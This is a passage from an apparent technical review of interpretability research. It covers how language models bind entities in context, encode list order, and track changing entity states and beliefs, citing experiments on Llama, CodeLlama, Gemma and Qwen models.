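In nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, 98% to 99% of the squared distance between the average activations of different groups lay along these directions. The researchers also replaced the part of an activation along these directions with the same part from another sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions changed using KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. In Llama-3-8B, the divergence was 0.04 with a paraphrase, 0.36 with a sentence of different meaning from the same group, and 0.99 with a sentence from another group.

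Two paraphrases have nearly the same activation along these directions, so replacing one's with the other's changes little. The small effect of this replacement is therefore less informative than it looks, but it does confirm that the similarity holds for paraphrases the researchers had not used to find the directions.

Each group also has its own directions. Dasgupta and colleagues say they found repeatable local structure, not one projection that works for every meaning. This is weak stability by the standards set out earlier, because the directions that identify a question about France's language may not work for a question about rivers. The tests also used the last token of each sentence, so they don't show whether "France" itself has the same activation in each paraphrase.

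### Binding IDs

Suppose a passage places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. Knowing who Alice and Bob are in general does not help a model here. To answer where Bob lives, it has to connect him to Thailand and not to France. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models do this by attaching a matching label, a binding ID, to both members of each pair. In their account, the activations for the k-th pair are

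activation at the person = f(person) + b(k)

activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The vectors b(k) and c(k) depend only on the pair's number, not on who or what is in the pair. When a question mentions Bob, the model searches for the country whose label matches his.

They first tested whether each activation can be replaced separately. Using LLaMA 30B, they replaced the activations at "France", in all layers, with those at the first country in another passage. They kept all the other activations in the passage fixed, so the change could affect only how the model answered the question. The model then connected Alice to the new country and still connected Bob to Thailand. Replacing a person worked the same way. So the activations at a name carry both the name and its label.

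To test the sum itself, the researchers estimated the difference between the first and second labels by averaging over 500 passages. They then added this difference to one activation and subtracted it from the other, which should swap the labels and leave the names unchanged. The table shows how often the model's answers still matched the original passage.

| Labels exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
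|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the two countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the two people | 0% | 1% |
| Between the countries and between the people | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging one set of labels reversed the answers, and exchanging both restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The labels also form a continuous space. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced them with mixtures of the original labels, the model still answered correctly if the two new labels were far enough apart, but accuracy fell to about 50% when they were close together.

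The labels partly carried over between tasks. In passages with three people and three countries, the model's accuracy was 88% when the label differences came from the same kind of passage, 80% when they came from a task about fruit, 71% from one about coloured shapes, and only 47% from one with short biographies. Chance was 33%. The researchers also found one question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism. So the label for "second pair" is largely the same whoever is in the pair, and similar but not identical across several kinds of text.

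Stability across positions is harder to establish. The models in this study use position when attention compares two tokens, so the researchers could change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. They shifted the apparent positions of the activations for Alice and Bob until they had swapped places, and the answers barely changed. The same test with the countries produced a small drift, which the researchers attribute to a general preference for later items.

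This rules out a model that finds Bob's country from the tokens' positions when the question arrives. But the model had computed each activation at its original position before the researchers moved it. If the label amounted to "the name at token 11", it would have moved with the activation and the test would have given the same result. One transfer result makes this less likely, because labels from passages that list all the people before any of the countries, which puts the names at different positions, still gave 87% accuracy.

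### Order, not token position

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, separated the two possibilities more directly. They used passages about seven boxes. In one passage, Box Z holds the coffee, Box M the stone and Box H the map, and the text ends with the unfinished sentence "Box Z contains the". They applied PCA to the activations at the second mention of the box in 1,000 examples. In the middle layers of Llama-2 7B, and most clearly at layer 8, the activations were ordered along one direction by the box's position in the original list. The later mention of a box therefore carries information about that position, which they call the order ID.

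Adding a phrase such as "I see that" or "There is no particular reason" to the start of the passage moves every box to a later token but keeps the boxes in the same order. The signal correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the length of the added phrase. In another test, the researchers padded the passages with copies of one fixed statement so that boxes at different places in the order appeared at the same token position. The signal still followed the boxes' order.

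This is good evidence that the code is the same across positions, at least over short distances. The quoted phrases are only a few tokens long, and the seven boxes always came in a single short list.

To test whether the model uses the order signal, Dai and colleagues moved the activation for the first box along the direction in equal steps. One step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", the contents of the second box, and two steps changed it to "map". But three steps gave "map" again instead of "coat", and four gave "string", the contents of the fifth box. Successive places in the order seem to occupy neighbouring ranges along a line, so a step can fall short of the next range or skip one.

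The order ID doesn't record which things belong together. When the researchers rewrote the passages so that objects and boxes were no longer related ("I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E"), their order signals still matched and were only slightly weaker. A model that relied on order alone would put the apple in Box E even though the text doesn't.

Tang and colleagues came close to testing the order signal across time. In CodeLlama-13B, they found one set of directions that carry order for objects in the opening description and another for objects that arrive later, in sentences such as "Put the watch into Box 1". Each set worked almost as well for the other kind of object, although the attention heads that first link objects to boxes were mostly different. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a subspace for binding kept its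 overall structure when parts of a passage were missing or reordered, and that steering within it still changed the model's answers.

### How a later mention leads back to an earlier one

An order ID at the second mention of a name is useful only if the model can match it to something at the first mention. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced this process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model must say what Carla believes the cup contains.

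They call the mechanism a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as "second character". One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the content that may be needed later. The other, the pointer, sits at a later token, and attention uses it to find the matching address and retrieve the content. For the question about Carla, the steps are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at "Carla" and "cup" contain order IDs that mark them as the second character and the second object.
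2. In layers 33 to 38, the activation at "coffee" contains copies of both order IDs as an address, along with an order ID of its own, "second drink".
3. By layer 34, the final token has pointers to the second character and the second object. Attention matches them to the address at "coffee" and retrieves "second drink".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" serves as a pointer in turn, and the model retrieves the word "coffee".

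The best evidence for the third step is that an activation copied from one story into another can produce an answer that is right in neither. The researchers wrote a second story with the characters and objects in reverse order and with new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the activation at the final token from this story into the original one. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as expected if the activation already contained the word. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the activation at those layers must have contained something like "first drink".

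Prakash and colleagues note that the address and the pointer only have to match after attention multiplies each by a different learned matrix, so they need not be identical vectors. The model could encode "second character" one way at "coffee" and another way at the end of the question, and still work. In the earlier classification, this is stability up to a linear map. A probe for order trained at the first mention could fail at the later one even though the model connects the two.

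Each of these experiments used 80 two-character stories about which the model had answered a question correctly. The question repeats the character's name exactly, as it does in the studies of Alice and Bob and of the boxes. These experiments therefore don't show whether the model would link a nickname, a job title or "she" to the same order ID, although most texts refer back to people in these ways.

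### Longer lists

Order becomes less reliable with more entities. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using lists of up to 20 groups of entities. They designed pairs of passages in which different mechanisms lead to different answers. In the original passage of one pair, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

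In the second passage, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the activation at the final token from the second passage into the original, at a layer just before the model retrieves its answer. The new answer depends on what that activation contains:

| Mechanism | What the copied activation refers to | Answer in the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
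| Lexical | The pair that includes Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie", wherever it occurs | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself for groups at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, so the order signal was still present but imprecise. Crowding may be part of the reason, since Feng and Steinhardt found that models confuse labels that are close together, and a group in the middle of a list has neighbours on both sides.

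The other two mechanisms compensate for the blur, and which one the model uses depends on whether the question gives the earlier word or the later one. In "Tim loves tea", the activation at "tea" can include information about Tim because Tim comes first, so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by finding the token whose activation carries Tim's name. This doesn't work for "Who loves tea?", because the activation at "Tim" cannot contain information about a later word. The model instead uses a pointer to "Tim" itself.

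Copying a finished answer would also produce "pie", so that result alone does not establish the reflexive mechanism. The researchers therefore copied the activation from a second passage whose answer, "cod", did not occur in the original. The model did not answer "cod", which fits the activation being a pointer to a word that the original lacked. Copying at the next layer did produce "cod", so by then the activation contained the word itself.

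Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula for the score of each group i in the list:

score(i) = w × (bell curve around the positional group) + (a bonus if i is the lexical group) + (a bonus if i is the reflexive group)

The bell curve is narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle, and the bonuses depend on the group's position in the list. The formula, fitted to Gemma 2 2B's answers after thousands of such copies, made predictions that scored 0.95 on average, where 1 means identical probabilities. A model that always picked the exact positional group scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every group equal probability. The earlier account, based on order alone, thus works for two or three pairs but fails for twenty.

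Distance also weakens the order signal. The researchers inserted filler, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The mechanisms stayed much the same when the passage became ten times as long. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, however, the positional information almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical mechanism weakened too. The independence from token position that Dai and colleagues found with short phrases therefore does not extend to thousands of tokens. The order signal may fade over such distances, or the model may encode order differently. Copying a whole activation cannot distinguish these explanations, but comparing a probe trained on short passages with one trained on long passages, and testing both on long passages, could.

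## Whether models keep an updated record of entity states

Testing whether a model represents the apple's location in the same way at positions 6 and 600 assumes that it represents the location at both, which it may not. Suppose a passage moves the apple from Box 1 to Box 2. The model might keep a running record, working out the new contents of both boxes immediately and storing them in the activations of the tokens it is reading. Alternatively, it might retrieve the information on demand, combining the relevant sentences only when a question about Box 2 arrives.

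Most researchers study whether models track entity states with the box task, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster introduced in 2023. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, a passage lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes up to twelve changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with an unfinished line for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the". If Box 1 starts with a peach, then the watch is put into it and the apple is moved there from Box 0, the right answer is the peach, the watch and the apple.

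If a model keeps a running record, its activations after the last change should contain the contents of all seven boxes, whichever box the last line asks about. If it retrieves the contents on demand instead, the activations should contain the contents of only one box, and only after its name appears in the passage.

### Earlier evidence for updating

The idea that language models keep an updated record of entity states goes back to *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). Li, Nye and Andreas studied two older models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. Alchemy consists of instructions for pouring, draining and mixing coloured liquids in beakers, and TextWorld is a text-based game with rooms, containers and keys. They fine-tuned the models on these texts, then trained linear probes to predict the final state of each beaker or object. In Alchemy,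 the probe received the average activation over the words describing the beaker's initial contents.

| Method | Beakers right (Alchemy) | Entities right (TextWorld) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

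In Alchemy, the probe on T5 closed only about a third of the gap between guessing "no change" and a perfect score, and it got every beaker right in 14.3% of cases. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) write in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* that Kim and Schuster later found that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

Li, Nye and Andreas got better evidence by editing T5's activations. They wrote two texts about the same beakers, one in which the first beaker is emptied and one in which the second is. In the activations from the first text, they replaced the part for the second beaker's description with the same part from the second text. With this combination, which no actual text had produced, T5 wrote instructions consistent with both beakers being empty 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two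 original texts.

BART and T5 process their input with an encoder, which takes in the whole text at once and lets attention run in both directions. The activations at a beaker's first description can therefore depend on a later instruction, which is how the probe could read the final contents there. In a decoder-only model, those activations are fixed before the model processes the instruction. The study therefore shows that a language model can represent the outcome of a change, but it does not show that the model updates a record while reading.

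Some decoder-only models compute the current state at every position, but only after being trained to do so. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to output the current order after each rearrangement.

The obvious method would be to take the previous order and apply the latest move. The researchers found no evidence that the models did this. In many of them, the activations instead matched a method that combines moves in blocks that double in length. If aₜ is the move at position t, the activation there after layer l encodes the combined effect of the last 2ˡ moves:

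aₜ₋₂ˡ₊₁ … aₜ₋₁ aₜ

The block covers two moves after one layer, four after two, and eight after three. Once it reaches back to the start, it gives the current order, so seven layers are enough for 100 moves. Other models first computed whether the total number of swaps so far was odd or even, then used a similar method for the rest.

The later layers therefore encode the current order at every position, but the model does not compute it by updating the order from the previous position. Activations in the earlier layers encode how to rearrange the objects, not where the objects are, so a probe for the current order would fail there even though the model is computing that order. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

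### Probing for all the boxes or just one

Tang and colleagues tested ordinary language models, mainly CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model that Meta released in 2023. They fitted a separate linear probe for each object to the activation at "the", the last token before the answer.

Global probes had to predict which of the seven boxes, if any, held the object, so chance was about 0.12. For objects that the passage had mentioned, their accuracy stayed below 0.3 at every layer. Local probes had to predict only whether the object was in the box that the last line asked about, and they reached nearly 0.9, with chance at 0.5. Probes for whether the passage had mentioned an object at all were also accurate. The activation thus contained information about objects in other boxes, but little about which boxes they were in. The pattern was the same in Llama-3.1-70B.

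By the final "the", the passage has already named the box in question, so a model might no longer hold a record of the others. Probing at the full stop after the last change would be a fairer test. Tang and colleagues probed there and at the other tokens of the last line, and report that the probes worked best at "the".

The local accuracy of 0.9 is high partly because it counts objects in other boxes that the probes correctly ruled out. Local probes found only 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they placed there were really there.

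A model could also spread its record over the text by storing each box's contents at the latest mention of that box. To test this, Tang and colleagues probed the model's activations at the box number in each change, such as the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1", for everything in the box at that point. In CodeLlama-13B, the probes found 29% of the objects, and only 13% of the objects they predicted were actually in the box. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 51% and 15%. However, the researchers tested only the last layer, where a model may keep little besides what it needs to predict the next token.

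The model might still apply the changes one by one at the final token, one per layer. Probes for a box's earlier contents would then peak in accuracy at earlier layers than probes for its final contents. Tang and colleagues found that both kinds of probe peaked at about the same layers, and that probes for the earlier contents were less accurate. They conclude that the model combines all the relevant changes in parallel. The earlier contents are partly readable because they overlap with the final ones.

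### How the models handle removal

A model without a running record needs another way to leave the jar out of its answer after "Remove the jar from Box 2". Tang and colleagues compared the model's scores for each object with and without such a sentence. The sentence raised the scores of most objects in the passage but raised the removed object's score least, so that object fell in the ranking. The effect was weaker but still present when the last line was about a different box.

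Researchers suspected that the model attaches a "remove tag" to the object, and looked for it with 700 probes, one for each pair of box and object. Each probe predicted whether the object had never been in the box, was still in it, or had been removed. Two tokens in the removal sentence contained this information, the object ("jar") and the box number ("2"). The probes were more accurate at the box number.

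The researchers then erased the information by removing the probes' directions from the activations, one layer at a time. Erasing it at "jar" in an early layer made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number did not, even when they erased it in many layers at once or pushed the activation towards "is there". So the signal at the box number, though easier to decode, apparently did not affect the answer.

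This result has an odd implication. The token "jar" comes before "Box 2" in the sentence, so the tag there cannot contain the box number. It marks the jar as removed from everywhere. In the standard task this causes no errors, because each object is in only one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 passages for each of three situations in which it should cause errors:

| Situation | Object wrongly missing, 13B | Object wrongly missing, 70B | Errors fixed by erasing the tag, 13B | Errors fixed by erasing the tag, 70B |
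|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3, the passage removes it from Box 0, and the last line asks about Box 3 | 84% | 49% | 66% | 59% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, the passage removes the one in Box 0, and the last line asks about Box 3 | 56% | 27% | 73% | 74% |
| The passage removes the peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0, and the last line asks about Box 0 | 62% | 1% | 24% | 50% |

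CodeLlama-13B fails in all three situations, as predicted. The pills are the clearest case. The hat passage contains an impossible instruction, which a person might also take for a slip of the pen. Llama-3.1-70B almost never loses the peach that returns, so the larger model must take some account of the order of events. (Its 1% amounts to about three passages, so the 50% in the last column means little.)

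### Redirecting retrieval after a swap

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) studied a smaller change. In the passage, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The items in Box R and Box S then switch places, and the question is which item Box R now contains.

In terms of binding IDs, the labels that link each box to its object, the rabbit has label 0, the sock 1 and the toy 2. The activations at "sock" come before the swap and cannot change, so they keep label 1. A model with a running record would have to write the new pairs into the activations of the swap sentence. Oh and Demberg propose that it keeps the old pairs and redirects the search when the question arrives. For a swap of the items with labels i and j, the redirection is

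ρ(k) = j if k = i
ρ(k) = i if k = j
ρ(k) = k otherwise

For a question about Box R, the model starts from label 0. The swap exchanges 0 and 1, so ρ(0) = 1, and the model retrieves the object labeled 1, the sock. For Box T, ρ(2) = 2, so the answer is still the toy.

To trace the information, they copied activations between passages that differed in one box or object. In Gemma 2 9B, the boxes' identity affected the answer mainly through tokens from the swap sentence onwards, while the object's identity went directly from its first mention to the final token. If the model had stored "Box R, sock" at the tokens of the swap sentence, the object's identity should have passed through them too.

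They then looked for the attention heads responsible. When they kept only 38 of the model's 672 heads active and replaced the outputs of the others with averages, the model chose the right object 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the rate for guessing among three objects. Small sets of heads also recovered most of the performance of Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

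One group of these heads seems to act as a pointer. To test this, Oh and Demberg wrote a second passage that lists Box S first, which makes the answer after the swap the first object in the list instead of the second. They copied only these heads' attention weights from that passage into the original run. The score for "rabbit", the first object in the original passage, rose by 6.79. In a control, the second passage kept the original order but had different objects, including an egg. Copying its attention weights raised the score for "egg" by only 0.26. So these heads determine which place in the list the model retrieves from, not which word is there.

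The attention heads find the place by matching labels, at least in Gemma 2 9B. Attention compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier ones. Changing the label in the query switched the pair that received most attention in 47% of cases, compared with 6% for a random change of the same size. Also changing the labels in the keys to match reduced the rate to 12%. In the two Llama models, changing the keys accounted for most of the effect, and changing both the queries and keys did not cancel it. Different models may therefore implement the same strategy in different ways.

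Oh and Demberg also compared two places for copying activations, the full stop after the swap and the colon just before the answer. Copying at the full stop shifted the answer only for Box R, while copying at the colon had a stronger effect for all three boxes. The stronger effect at the colon does little to distinguish the two accounts, because the model has to assemble its answer there under either one. The limited effect at the full stop is more informative, because a complete record at that token should have changed the answers for all the affected boxes. But copying a single token would also have a limited effect if the record were spread over several tokens of the swap sentence.

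The model does some processing before it reads the question, since the activations in the swap sentence contain information about the swap. It seems to store the swap itself but not the state that results. The experiments covered one swap at a time, apart from a check with more boxes and an additional, irrelevant swap, so they don't show how a model combines a long series of changes.

### Whether the probes could have missed a record

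Tang and colleagues' probes were linear, and each read a single token, so they could miss a record that is nonlinear or spread over many tokens. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, tried more powerful methods on short stories about four people who walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. If Mary picks up the football and then walks to the garden, the football is now in the garden, although the sentence about her walk doesn't mention it.

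Liu took the activation at the end of each sentence from a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024. A linear probe predicted the objects' locations correctly 42.0% of the time. Liu then built a decoder that uses the whole series of activations to track where each person is and who holds each object. At each sentence, it estimates from the activation whether either has changed since the previous sentence. It then applies a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its holder is and a dropped object stays where it was. The decoder was right 98.1% of the time, and 97.3% when it used only the activations up to the current sentence.

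The decoder tracked the entity states itself, so the jump from 42% to 98% does not show that the model keeps a record of them. Liu ran the same decoder on the starting vectors of each sentence's tokens, which contain nothing about earlier sentences, and it scored 98.5%. Each sentence describes one event, so the decoder can get the current state by adding up the events, whether or not the model has done so.

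The same study offers some evidence against a nonlinear record. When Liu applied the decoder's small neural network to each sentence separately, the network reached only 46.2% after the fixed rule was applied. A nonlinear probe thus seems to recover little more from the end of the sentence than a linear one does, at least in that layer.

A record spread over many tokens is harder to rule out, because a probe with access to enough of the text can recover the answer from the text alone. Such a probe would have to clearly outperform the same probe on the starting vectors, but Liu's decoder already does so well on those vectors that there is almost no room for improvement. Stories in which each sentence is hard to interpret without the earlier ones would make a better test.

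A more basic doubt about Tang and colleagues' result is that the models often got the boxes' contents wrong, so they can hardly have had an accurate record of them. CodeLlama-13B gave the exact contents of a non-empty box in at most 28.5% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 26% to 56%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy to between 57% and 91%, but the researchers ran the probes without examples. They note elsewhere that examples may change the mechanism a model uses. The objection applies less to the test across layers, which included only passages on which the model had answered correctly. It mostly doesn't apply to Oh and Demberg's result, because three of their four models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly.

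### What the task rewards

Models seem to keep a record when their training makes one useful at every step. Othello-GPT needs the board to predict each legal move, and the models trained on rearrangements had to output the current order after every move. In the box task, the contents of the boxes matter only after the last line begins. Tang and colleagues also suspect that naming the objects in every change ("Remove the jar") makes tracking them largely unnecessary, because the model can find the names later. This explanation fits the results so far, but nobody has tested it by varying only how often a model needs the current state to predict the text.

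The artificial wording may also make the task harder. Drożdż and Heilbron replaced it with short, more natural stories in which people carry objects between places. Each question asked where one object had ended up, and the researchers counted a model as correct if it gave the right continuation a higher probability than a wrong one. In the Pythia family of open models, accuracy rose from 53.5% with 70 million parameters to 89.6% with 12 billion. Human readers, with 40 seconds for each story, chose the right place 79.3% of the time, a level that the Pythia model with 410 million parameters had already reached. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B were almost always right, even with four objects and four places.

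These results refute the idea, suggested by earlier results on the box task, that only very large models or models trained on code can follow such changes. They don't show how the models do it. A model can often find where an object ended up by retrieving the last sentence about that object, but it may have to combine several sentences to answer a question about the contents of a box.

### Newer models and written reasoning

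The models in these experiments are fairly old, and none of them wrote out its reasoning before answering. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested two more recent open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, with and without reasoning. Each model had to archive files without touching any that were locked. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had been switched, but not whether the file was now locked or unlocked. The test is strict because the current value is nowhere in the text, so the model has to compute it.

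Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file, compared with about 2% with reasoning. The researchers also asked the model directly whether each file was locked, and measured how often it gave a locked file a higher "locked" score than an unlocked one, where 0.5 is chance. For files whose lock had not changed since the text last stated it, the result was 0.99. When the lock had changed an odd number of times, making the stated value out of date, the result was 0.28 without reasoning and 0.77 with it. Without reasoning, the model was therefore mostly repeating the old value, as one would expect if it retrieves statements instead of updating a record.

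Linear probes on Qwen3-8B's activations showed a similar decline, scoring 0.83 to 0.97 on current values but 0.47 to 0.69 on outdated ones. Overall, they scored 0.79, barely above the 0.77 of a classifier that only counted the words in the prompt. Much of what the probes detected may therefore have been the prompt's wording rather than a record of the locks.

Some of Qwen3.5-9B's layers use linear attention and so carry a running memory that changes at every token. The model still scored 0.56 on outdated values, close to chance, with or without reasoning, so such a memory evidently does not guarantee that its contents are up to date. If the architecture were the main obstacle, this model should have done better.

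A model that reasons in writing can keep its record of entity states in the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens serve as the model's state, and that the model has to reconstruct whatever it needs from them at each step. The model also stores the activations of earlier tokens, but it could recompute them from the same text.

Mouseli and Moayedi's results support this view, at least for Qwen3-8B. They gave the model a history in which a file was locked, together with reasoning it had written for a history in which the file was unlocked. The model moved the file in 43 of 114 cases, almost as often as when the file was unlocked (45 of 114). It never moved the file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked history.

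Written records also go out of date. When an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked and a later message locked it, Qwen3-8B without new reasoning moved the file anyway in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 of 75 when the researchers had deleted the notes. With the notes in place and new reasoning, it moved the file in 21 cases. In the remaining errors, the same file's lock had also changed earlier, and numbering the messages roughly halved the errors.

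In another test, Qwen3-8B still broke the rule in 32% of its attempts when the researchers placed a correct table of every file's lock and location directly before its command. The rate was 49% without the table and 6% when the model reasoned first. With the table, the model answered questions about the locks perfectly, but it often moved files that the table listed as locked.

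## Belief updates as movement along a fixed structure

When a story moves from Tuesday to Wednesday, a stable code puts the later activations at a different point on the same ring of weekdays. If the code itself changes, the whole ring turns or stretches, and Tuesday moves to a new point. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found a possible example of such a change, in which the path of activations through the middle layers of Gemma-2-27B became straighter as the context grew.

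"Movement" is a figure of speech here, because activations at earlier tokens never change. The path consists of separate activations, one per token.

To tell the two kinds of change apart, researchers need to know the true value at every token, which they rarely do in ordinary text. Much of the best evidence therefore comes from artificial data with a hidden variable, where they can calculate the probability a perfect reader would assign to each possible value of that variable after each token. They call this set of probabilities a belief, a term that implies nothing about what a model experiences.

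### A triangle of beliefs

The idea goes back to Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated data with hidden Markov models, which have a few internal states and write one token at each step from state to state. A reader sees the tokens but not the states. One of their examples writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading in the middle can gradually work out what comes next:

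| Digits seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random digit | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Three of these beliefs give the same chance for the next digit but different chances for the digits after it, so a reader needs to keep track of more than the chance for the next digit.

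In general, let η be the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix of chances that the process writes token x while moving from one given state to another. After the reader sees x,

new belief = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

With three states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one state. Each token moves the belief to another point in the same triangle.

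For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three states and the tokens A, B and C. It stays in its current state 90% of the time, and each state has a favourite token that it writes 85% of the time. The possible beliefs form an intricate fractal inside the triangle. The researchers trained a small transformer, with four layers and 64 numbers per activation, to predict the next token in sequences of up to ten. They then used linear regression to find a map from the final-layer activation a to the calculated belief b:

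b ≈ Wa + c

The map reproduced the fractal even when it was fitted to 20% of the data and tested on the rest. When the beliefs were shuffled among the sequences, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the method does not always find a fractal.

A second process allowed 36 possible beliefs, many of which led to the same prediction for the next token. No single layer of the model trained on it represented these beliefs well, but the activations of all layers joined together did. A researcher who probes one layer can therefore miss a belief that the model represents.

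### One map for all positions

Shai and colleagues fitted W to activations from all ten positions at once. The success of this single map is weaker evidence for a shared code than it seems. Suppose the model represented the belief at each position along a different pair of directions, with all 20 directions perpendicular to one another. They would fit within the 64 available dimensions. A linear map could then add up ten separate readouts, nine of which would be zero at any given position, and the regression would recover the triangle even though no two positions shared a code. A pooled probe fails on the rotating code described earlier because that code reuses the same two dimensions, so opposite directions cancel out. Fitting the map at positions 1 to 5 and testing it at positions 6 to 10 would distinguish a shared code from separate ones.

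Later work makes separate codes unlikely. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers on the same family of processes. They applied PCA, which uses no information about the beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the leading directions of the final activations. Separate codes would have spread the variance over many more directions. They also examined the vectors that attention moves from earlier tokens to the current one. The vectors from a given token, such as A, pointed the same way at every position, though the one from the first position was shorter. So an A shifts the belief in the same direction wherever it occurs.

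The same study explains how a transformer can compute beliefs without updating them step by step. Attention combines all the earlier tokens at once, so the model starts from π, the belief of a reader who has seen nothing, and adds a separate correction for each token:

belief ≈ π + Σ (belief about the current state from token s alone − π)

Older tokens are less informative about the current state. In one of the models, the correction shrank by a factor of 0.55 with every step back, so a token five steps back counted for about 5% as much as the current one. The attention weights closely followed this pattern. The sum of these corrections is an approximation because it treats the tokens as independent evidence. The feed-forward block then transforms the sum into nearly the right shape.

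So the belief moves through the triangle from token to token, but the model recomputes the point from the tokens each time rather than shifting the previous one. The models in the box task seem to do something similar, working out a box's contents when they are needed.

Texts usually have more than one hidden variable. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent hidden processes into one stream of tokens. A belief about every combination of states would need 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would need 10. The trained transformer used about 10 and represented each process in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, so it could update one belief without disturbing the rest.

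It is less clear whether large language models contain such shapes. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 candidates from a search of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their counterparts with more corners. The main test was whether an activation's position within the shape predicted more than any single SAE feature did. Three candidates clearly passed for points near the corners and four for points in the interior, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary.

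### A switch from 300 to 700

Sarfati and colleagues studied belief updates in a ready-made language model, Llama-3.2-1B. They prompted it with lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as "533,460,689". After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number come close to that distribution. The researchers can therefore choose the mean and the spread (standard deviation) and check the model's estimates of both in its output.

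They collected activations for means from 300 to 700 with the spread fixed at 100, and for spreads from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. In PCA plots, each set formed a smooth curve, and the two curves were at right angles. Other Llama models and models from two other families had similar curves. When they added the shift along one curve for a new mean to the shift along the other for a new spread, the result did not match the true average activation for that combination, so the model does not represent the two quantities independently.

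They then changed the distribution partway through a list. The first 1,000 numbers had a mean of 300 and the rest a mean of 700, with a spread of 100 throughout. The mean of the model's predictions quickly reached the new value, but their spread first grew, then took about 300 tokens to return to 100. The activations therefore passed through a region of high uncertainty between 300 and 700 instead of moving along the curve of means.

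Sarfati and colleagues compared this with an observer that assumes all the numbers come from one normal distribution. By their formulas, 300 numbers after the switch, this observer would expect a mean of 392 and a spread of 196, while the model was already close to 700 and 100. The observer, which they call "ideal", is ideal only if the distribution never changes. An observer that allowed for sudden changes would also adapt faster.

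The best evidence here for a fixed structure comes from a longer list, with ten blocks of 1,000 numbers that alternated between the two means. In the plots, the activations kept returning to the same two regions, which should have moved if the code had drifted much. But the plots show only a few directions, and the researchers did not report how closely the activations matched from one visit to the next, so they could have missed a small drift or one in other directions. The model also switched between the regions faster and more directly each time, so its path depended on the earlier switches as well as the latest numbers.

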